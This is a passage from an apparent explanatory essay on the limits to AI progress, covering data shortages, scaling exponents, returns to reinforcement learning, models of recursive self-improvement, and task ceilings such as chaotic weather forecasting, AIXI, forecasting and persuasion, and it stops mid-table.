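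Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI needs a different kind of learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he bases this on the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts out almost random and learns nearly everything by one general method. That method must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

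Byrnes calls the method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes that language models don't have it and never will, however much data or reinforcement learning developers add. A person can work out how to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Byrnes expects that an AI using the brain's method would do the same, without anyone preparing practice tasks for it. If he is right, Reed's problem applies to language models but not to AI in general.

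Byrnes also guesses that such a system would need perhaps a thousandth of the computing that language models took to train in 2022. The largest training run of that year in Epoch AI's records is Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a gaming computer doing 10^14 operations a second could finish in about ten months. This amount is 1/400 of Forethought's estimate of what a brain computes in 30 years, so he is assuming that much of the brain's activity isn't needed.

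An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes replies that simple ideas, such as suitcases with wheels, can take a long time to discover. That is fair, but it also means this method could take a long time to find. Researchers have studied the cortex for decades, and he says himself that dozens of theories about it contradict one another. Arguing that the method exists doesn't establish that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes suggests 5 to 25 years but admits that he doesn't really know. Some neuroscientists would also dispute that the cortex is so uniform, or that it starts with so little built in.

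### A wall, a cost or a change of method

In December 2023 Patel's sceptic expected good text to run out within a year. He said that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could give a model new abilities, and that synthetic data was the only way round the shortage. That same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall AI at 10 per cent.

The sceptic was partly right about the text, at least for the companies that publish their figures, whose training sets have stayed at around 30 trillion tokens since the spring of 2025. But he was wrong about what would follow, because models have become much more capable over the same period. OpenAI's nearly flat scores for predicting text also suggest that most of the gains came from later stages of training. His argument fails at its first step because models can also produce training data by attempting problems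 and checking the results.

So far, the limited supply of data has mainly forced developers to change their method, and the new method costs more. Web text was almost free, whereas practice tasks take engineers' time and a lot of compute. Genewein and colleagues expect that data may slow AI progress without stopping it, provided that developers can keep using more compute to generate more data. This is reasonable for mathematics and software. In medicine or management, compute can produce many proposals, but somebody still has to treat the patients or run the company to find out which ones work.

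## Diminishing returns to computing power and research

AI progress could slow even in fields where data are plentiful and attempts are quick to check, because each gain takes more computing power and research than the last.

### The price of halving the error

If a scaling law has an exponent of 0.05, avoidable error is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is training compute. To halve the error, developers have to multiply C by

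2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = about 1 million

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and ten years of that growth would multiply it by about a million. To achieve that increase through spending alone, a company would have to go from a $500 million training run to a $500 trillion one, more than four times what the world produces in a year.

*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the exponent of 0.05 from a 2020 OpenAI study, in which prediction error fell from 6 to 3 as compute grew a millionfold. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling", though many people in the industry found the smooth trend encouraging. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the error again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that the halving after that was probably out of reach.

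OpenAI's exponent describes total error, including the part that no model can remove. The Chinchilla study fitted a formula that separates this part from avoidable error, and its exponents imply that avoidable error falls roughly as 1/C^0.15. Halving avoidable error would then take about 100 times as much compute instead of a million times. With this higher exponent, Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software would remove 98 per cent of avoidable error instead of 75 per cent.

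*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* objects to using that phrase for the scaling laws. Researchers have known about the low exponents since 2020, so results would have to be worse than the laws predict to be news. Headlines in late 2024 declaring that scaling was dead could have meant that the laws had failed, that companies had stopped increasing pretraining compute, or that more of it was no longer worth the price. The disappointment with OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 model in February 2025, which Transformer describes, supports the third interpretation. A model can fit the scaling law exactly and still not be worth buying if a cheaper one writes better code.

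### Why small falls in error matter

GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05, each step would have reduced it by only about 19 per cent. Yet GPT-2's writing usually became incoherent within a few sentences, while GPT-4 could pass difficult professional exams.

A small fall in a language model's error can reflect a large gain in ability, because the error is an average over all text, most of which needs little thought. Suppose one fragment in a thousand depends on reasoning, like the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. A model that can't follow the plot might give each of ten suspects a 10 per cent chance, which makes its error on that fragment ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that works out the answer has almost no error there. Averaged over the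 thousand fragments, the improvement is 0.0023. If the average error was 2, it has fallen by only about a tenth of one per cent, even though the second model can work out who the murderer is.

Small gains in reliability can also let an AI agent complete much longer tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a simple model of Ord's in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If the chance is 1 per cent, the agent completes half of all 69-minute tasks. If it is 0.1 per cent, the agent completes half of all tasks that take eleven and a half hours. Raising the success rate per minute from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the tasks it can complete half the time ten times as long. This improvement may still be hard to achieve, since it requires eliminating nine-tenths of the agent's failures in each minute of work.

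Whether returns look diminishing depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite without infinite intelligence, because an infinite horizon would only mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

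Ord accepts that the value of AI may grow much faster than its measured quality. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be the first that a company can trust with a whole job. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue even if extra spending improves quality very little, until they run short of something money can't quickly buy, such as electricity.

### Longer reasoning and more practice

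Since late 2024, much of AI progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the returns to these two methods, using charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models.

The first of those models, o1, took a mathematics test meant for excellent secondary-school students. With 100 times as much inference compute, its score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Raising it from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this: a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning took its score from 26 to 88 per cent.

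Ord then compared both methods with pretraining, where each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to two earlier estimates, a similar improvement takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so Ord estimates that it takes a million times as much compute. Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model may write thousands of fragments of text and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every fragment.

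Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they had used so little of it. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that housed them, and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more jump that would need relatively little extra compute.

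Ord's account of how much compute reinforcement learning needs looks right, since the later stages of training now often use as much as pretraining. But models kept improving through 2026 despite the extra compute required. Epoch AI found that improvement had accelerated on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. This fits Ord's description of where the gains came from, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other fields.

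The factor of a million is also very uncertain. It depends on a few charts, one of which had no numbers on its compute axis, and on two conversions from one kind of compute to another. If 300 times as much inference compute were enough to match a new GPT generation, the figure for reinforcement learning would fall to about 90,000. The charts also show the results of adding compute to the methods OpenAI used at the time, and companies have a strong incentive to find methods that learn more from each attempt.

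A different drawback of inference compute is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. An early version of o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on puzzles that, by Ord's estimate, a person would solve for under $5. The usual reply is that the cost falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that running a fixed AI workload becomes at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 now would cost about $1 in five years. Some answers are worth buying even at the original price, and developers can train the next model to produce them directly.

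### How fast methods improve

These costs are falling partly because algorithms are improving, and estimates of how much compute the improvements save each year vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the first four estimates in the table, which are converted here to yearly rates. Genewein and colleagues cite the last.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Uncertainty range |
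|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running models on graduate-level science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | not reported |
| Recent models across many benchmarks | 6 times | not given |

The fourth row comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of network with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at every scale.

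Suppose, for example, that a new network is no more efficient than the old one at 10^17 FLOP, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be 8 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 512 times as efficient at 10^26. Someone who measured only the largest models would report a huge advance in algorithms, though much of it appeared only because companies bought more chips. If their compute stopped growing, the advantage would stay at 512-fold.

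The finding counts against the expectation that software will keep improving at the same rate on a fixed number of chips. It also weakens Ord's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor and leave the poor exponent unchanged, because an advantage that grows with scale means that the exponent has improved. The transformer seems to have brought such an improvement when it replaced older networks. Ord thinks that somebody may discover a method with much better returns, since people learn from so little, and that it could be used straight away in the enormous data centres built for today's methods.

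### When AI does the research

AI systems can already do some of the work of improving AI. If better AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI, the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. A simple equation for this is

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A measures how good the AI is, k sets the initial speed, and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

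| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to improve a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | 79,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years | 98 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 30 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth slows but never stops. When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation gives an infinite A on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. If r is 1.1, it occurs about 15 years after the start. Values just above and just below 1 give similar results at first but diverge widely later.

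The economist Charles Jones supplied the usual explanation of r with a model of research that he published in 1995. In his model, the percentage growth of A is proportional to

L^λ / A^β

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easiest ideas first. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much progress. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress.

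Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and let A be the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers raise the growth rate of A by a factor of 1.52, but ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of 1.41. Overall, the growth rate rises by 7 per cent. In the growth equation, r is 1 + λ − β, or 1.1.

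Davidson and Houlden use r for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.2 in this example. The two quantities differ, but one is above 1 exactly when the other is. The ratio is easier to estimate because it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli compares several published estimates of r.

| Evidence | Central estimate of the ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
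| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, as used by Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, a second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli assumes that efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4 times. Other inputs can easily push the estimate below 1. If research effort includes the computing power used for experiments, which has grown faster than staff, the estimate falls to 0.8. If only Gundlach's scale-independent gains count as efficiency progress, it falls to about 0.1. So nobody knows whether AI research on a fixed set of chips would speed up or slow down.

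### Faster than exponential and still finite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. This seems impossible in economists' models only because they use the formula A^r for the rate of improvement. If the rate is A × log A instead, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows.

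Ord's more important point is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, there are at most 12 in a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by any date. For a singularity, the rounds have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

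In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined how computing speed could double infinitely many times within four years. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In practice, each round of improvement has a minimum length, which varies greatly with what is being improved. According to Ord, an AI can redesign the program that organises its own work in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement also run out soonest if nothing else changes.

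Even with a minimum generation time, improvement could be extremely fast, because its speed depends as much on the gain per generation as on the length of each one. Twelve monthly generations that each doubled efficiency would multiply it by 4,096 in a year, while twelve that each added 10 per cent would roughly triple it.

Ord describes a plausible course of events in four phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off. Observers in the second phase couldn't tell from the data how long it would last, because what happens later depends on returns that nobody has measured.

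Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion, including those of energy, silicon chips, neural networks and training data. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to answer some questions, and that the first AI to attempt self-improvement may be too limited to get past an early obstacle. He warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the highest of these limits.

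A drastic change does not require a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### Experiments, chips and people

The simplest growth models count AI researchers and ignore differences between them. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and models what share of them AI can do and how much work each chip gets done on them.

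Progress on one of these can't replace progress on the other. If AI becomes faster but can't do any new tasks, research has to wait for the people who do the rest. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. When people alone can do a share h of the tasks, and AI does the others instantly, research output can rise at most by a factor of

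1 / h^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. AI that did 90 per cent of the tasks could then raise output at most tenfold, with all the people working on the remaining tenth. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same AI could raise output up to about 370-fold. No one has measured σ for AI research, so human bottlenecks could be severe or fairly mild.

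Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion in 56 per cent of them, the range of tasks grew fast enough in 85 per cent, and both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli says the 49 per cent figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations.

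The confidence about tasks is hard to justify. Tadepalli's estimate uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. But in METR's results, GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks close to its horizon. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. That figure depends on how much work is in long tasks, and the sample contains only 15 tasks longer than four hours. It falls to 30 per cent if the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour.

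Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty instead compare research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. They assume an unlimited supply of AI pickers, so only the height limits progress. Tadepalli thinks this leaves out the chips needed to run the pickers. Tadepalli says that a later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), does separate the range of AI's abilities from its efficiency. It focuses on measuring how strongly progress responds overall, whereas Tadepalli derives the response from a model of individual tasks.

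Tadepalli's model leaves out what may be the most serious bottleneck, the chips that laboratories use for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has only enough chips to test one idea a week at the scale of its largest models. It would get 52 results a year, even if it had a million AI researchers proposing ideas.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that researchers could easily replace computing power if it was measured as the total used for research, but hardly at all if it was measured as the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models. Which measure is right depends on whether small experiments are enough. Gundlach's results suggest that they often aren't, because an improvement whose benefit grows with scale may look worthless in a small test.

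AI researchers might get around this by choosing better experiments, and there seems to be a lot of room for that. The Decoder reports on METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. Based on interviews with two of the most active contestants, each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A researcher who could tell in advance which ideas would fail would need far fewer experiments.

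### What AI has contributed so far

METR also gave the speedrun to six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, and they made only small contributions. This is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements, but the leading laboratories' own training programs are probably in a similar state.

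The best evidence from controlled experiments comes from ordinary programming. In early 2025, METR let experienced developers use AI on a random half of their tasks, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer than the rest. METR (2026) reports that in a later experiment, AI reduced the time by 18 per cent for developers from the first study and by 4 per cent for new ones, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much higher, because some developers and tasks that stood to gain most never entered the experiment. The developers weren't AI researchers, and newer models are more capable than the ones they used.

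Laboratories report much larger effects in their own work. Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by the staff time they take. It reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't check the figure, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals.

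Even if AI could do that 26 per cent instantly and without supervision, Tadepalli's formula would limit the gain in research output to a factor of about 1.4 with σ at 0, or 2.2 with σ at 0.61. At 90 per cent, the limits would be 10 and about 370. As AI's share of the work rises, progress could therefore speed up only moderately for some time, and then much more as the last human tasks disappear, provided the laboratory has enough chips for its experiments.

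## Limits set by the tasks themselves

Draughts, like noughts and crosses, has a known task ceiling. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The best result anyone can now get against their program, Chinook, is a draw.

Even in a solved game, the best result a program can achieve depends on its opponent, and it has more room to improve against people. Many moves preserve the draw, but some of them lead to positions where people often make mistakes, and a program that understood its opponent could choose those moves.

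### Problems without a fast or general method

Turing's proof about the halting problem applies to AI as much as to any other program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended it to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether a program will ever reveal a password. No AI can answer such a question correctly for every possible program.

This limit rarely matters in practice, because people want answers about particular programs. In 2009, for example, researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does exactly what its specification requires. Programmers can also write code that is easier to check.

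Intractable problems are similar. Finding the shortest route through a list of places is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every list. In 2006 a team nevertheless found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but their program could rule out huge groups of routes at once. A delivery company would also be happy with a route 1 per cent longer than the best. Genewein and colleagues also note that these limits often describe the worst case and that approximate solutions can need far less computing. The proof that human-like learning is intractable had this weakness too.

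Worst-case hardness matters most where people have deliberately created it, as in encryption. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried 10^27 of them every second would need, on average, more than 10^32 times the age of the universe to find the right one. An intelligent attacker would instead look for a mistake in the software or trick someone into handing over the key.

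Some hard problems may also turn out to be easier than computer scientists believe. Genewein and colleagues mention recent AI work that includes candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles must grow as the puzzles get larger. Even if one of these refutations is correct, the puzzles could still take far too long to solve.

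### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow roughly exponentially. If e is the error in the first measurement, L is the error that makes a forecast useless and d is the time errors take to double, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log2(L / e)

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times better extend the forecast by about 20 days, because they allow about ten more doublings (2^10 is 1,024). The next 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. To extend a 10-day forecast to a year, the measurements would have to become about 10^53 times better.

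The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the smallest starting errors in physics-based simulations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each further reduction in starting error therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first tenfold reduction added four days and each later one added half as many as the one before, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

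Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they looked for small changes to the recorded state of the atmosphere that would make GraphCast's forecast match what happened next. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they cut the forecast error after ten days by 86 per cent. A smaller set of forecasts, made with more precise arithmetic and a longer period to match, stayed useful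 for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33.

Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the right starting state, so they could not have made these forecasts in advance. Some of their changes to the starting state also seem to have made up for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting state and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts about as much. So the improvement alone doesn't show how much of the original error came from the measurements and how much from the model.

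Another complication is that AI weather models don't reproduce the very rapid growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn how these movements affect the large-scale weather on average, without the errors the movements introduce. Leaving the movements out seems to make the forecasts better. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time is useful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time, and so learns from more of the fast movements, is useful for only 2 days.

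Vonich and Hakim's experiment is good evidence that the two-week limit is less certain than it seemed, but nobody knows how to find the right starting state in advance. Current AI models also have trouble with long forecasts. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the nine models tested became unstable when run for a simulated year.

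Researchers have set limits too low before. By one estimate, forecasting the weather purely from past records would take 10^30 years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day like today, so the limit applied to that method, not to forecasting itself.

### Missing information and slow experiments

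More data doesn't always help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. American election polls, for example, often get answers from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they contact. Suppose that 2 per cent answer and 55 per cent of those support a candidate. Her known supporters are then 1.1 per cent of the people contacted, and nobody knows how the other 98 per cent would have answered, so her support among everyone contacted could be anything from 1.1 to 99.1 per cent. Contacting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

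Pollsters get much more precise results by assuming that people who don't answer vote like similar people who do. Even a more intelligent pollster couldn't check this assumption from the poll itself.

Medicine has a version of the problem that no survey could fix. If a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what drug B would have done for her. Suppose a perfect trial finds that each drug cures half of the patients. Both drugs might cure the same half, or each might cure exactly the patients whom the other fails. In the second case, doctors could cure everyone by choosing the right drug for each patient, but they couldn't distinguish the two cases from the cure rates alone, however many patients took part.

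Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's kind of AI will deal with missing data better than people do. They also say that a different type of data can solve such problems, such as official records of incomes that people refuse to report. An AI that was good at finding or collecting the right data could therefore do better than people, even if it drew no better conclusions from existing data.

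Collecting new data often means waiting for experiments, though money can sometimes shorten the wait. If 1 per cent of unvaccinated people catch a disease each year, a group of 3,000 takes 40 months to produce 100 infections, and a group of 30,000 takes four. But a trial of any size would still need ten years to show whether a vaccine works for that long.

### What the limits rule out

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on a superintelligence into six kinds. The table adds an example of each and a related question that can't be answered from the limit alone.

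| Kind of limit | Something it rules out | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Sending a signal faster than light | How intelligent a computer of a given size could be |
| Real time | Observing ten years of side effects in a week | Whether an early blood test could predict them |
| Physical manipulation | Building a city instantly | How quickly robots could build one |
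| Ignorance and limited control | Predicting a chaotic system exactly from rough measurements | Which extra measurements would be enough |
| Complexity | Probably, a fast exact method for every NP-hard problem | Whether the cases people care about are hard |
| Logic | A program that solves the halting problem | Whether one particular program halts |

They concede that the list can't settle whether some feats, such as curing ageing, are possible. No known law of physics forbids a cure for ageing. Proving that a treatment adds 30 years to human life would take decades, but experiments on mice, which live for two or three years, could give strong evidence much sooner. The time that experiments take therefore affects how soon we could be sure of a cure, but gives little evidence about whether one exists.

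In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists use this term for the benefit of adding one more unit of something. A tenth tractor does little for a farm with one field, because the farm is short of land. To judge the returns to intelligence, Amodei looks for what else a task needs. His list includes the speed of the outside world, data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

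Amodei expects these obstacles to matter most at first, because intelligent systems will gradually find ways around many of them, such as better laboratory methods or smaller trials. Trials could plausibly use half as many patients if the drugs were better, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than if progress depended only on thinking speed, given how much faster he imagines AI thinking than people. The figure is his guess, and he runs a company that would profit from such a speed-up.

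### The best possible agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that does as well as possible on average over all computable tasks. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It isn't given any information about what kind of world it is in, so it starts by considering every world that a computer program could simulate.

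AIXI treats simple worlds as more likely. A world whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2^-K, so a 10-bit world starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit world with about one in a million. As observations come in, AIXI lowers the weight of worlds that predicted them badly.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is

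score = sum over all worlds of 2^-K × V

where V is the average total reward that the agent earns in that world. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, though it isn't the best at everything. A program built for chess would beat it in their first game, because AIXI would still be learning the rules.

The theory also limits how quickly anything can learn from data. Suppose a learner predicts a string of 0s and 1s produced by an unknown rule, always choosing the digit favoured by the greater total weight of rules. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to rules that have now failed. The true rule, which is K bits long, never fails, so its weight of 2^-K always remains. The total starts at no more than 1 and can be halved only K times before it reaches 2^-K, so the learner makes at most K mistakes. For a 100-bit rule, that is at most 100 mistakes,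 however long the string is. No method could do much better on average, because a rule of about that length can list 100 random digits, and any learner would guess about half of them wrong.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and, by Turing's result, couldn't always tell which of them would produce an answer. Programmers can approximate AIXI by trying only short programs for a limited time. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so this approach soon requires too much computation to be practical.

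AIXI therefore shows that intelligence, measured this way, has an upper bound. Genewein and colleagues describe a long continuum below it, on which a better algorithm or more computing power can in principle always bring some improvement. The theory gives no reason to think that the continuum stops at the human level, and it does not indicate how far along it an affordable machine could get.

Even AIXI would be subject to the other limits. It would predict a fair coin correctly half the time. For the unanswered poll, it would have to rely on its preference for simple explanations, and Dominitz and Manski deny that there is any good reason to think simple worlds are more likely than complex ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that the weights AIXI gives to explanations depend on the programming language used to measure their length. The "no free lunch"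 theorem implies that every learner needs some preference of this kind, but the choice of preference affects what "best possible" means.

### Is there room above trained humans?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people are already close to the limit on many important tasks because the results depend heavily on chance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at two such tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they were comparing AI especially with teams of people using simple software.

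The usual way to score a forecast shows why there might be so little room. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, her penalty is (p − 1)^2 if it happens and p^2 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an average penalty of 0.21. Somebody who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, only slightly worse.

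However, the 70 per cent depends on what a forecaster can find out. One who finds a relevant document that others missed might reasonably move to 95 per cent. Few human forecasters would go to the trouble of reading election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, but the AI forecasting company Preseen had an agent do so for one question, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company.

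AI forecasting has improved quickly this year. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its benchmark. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

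This doesn't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI has only matched people, not beaten them, and luck matters a lot in a single tournament. *Telling the Future* compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. AI also seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought it was still worse than superforecasters at these. If human performance were the limit, AI should now stop improving, but *Telling the Future* lists several flaws that look fixable, such as agents failing to open some web pages. The next few tournaments will be a better test than the last one.

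The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

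| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

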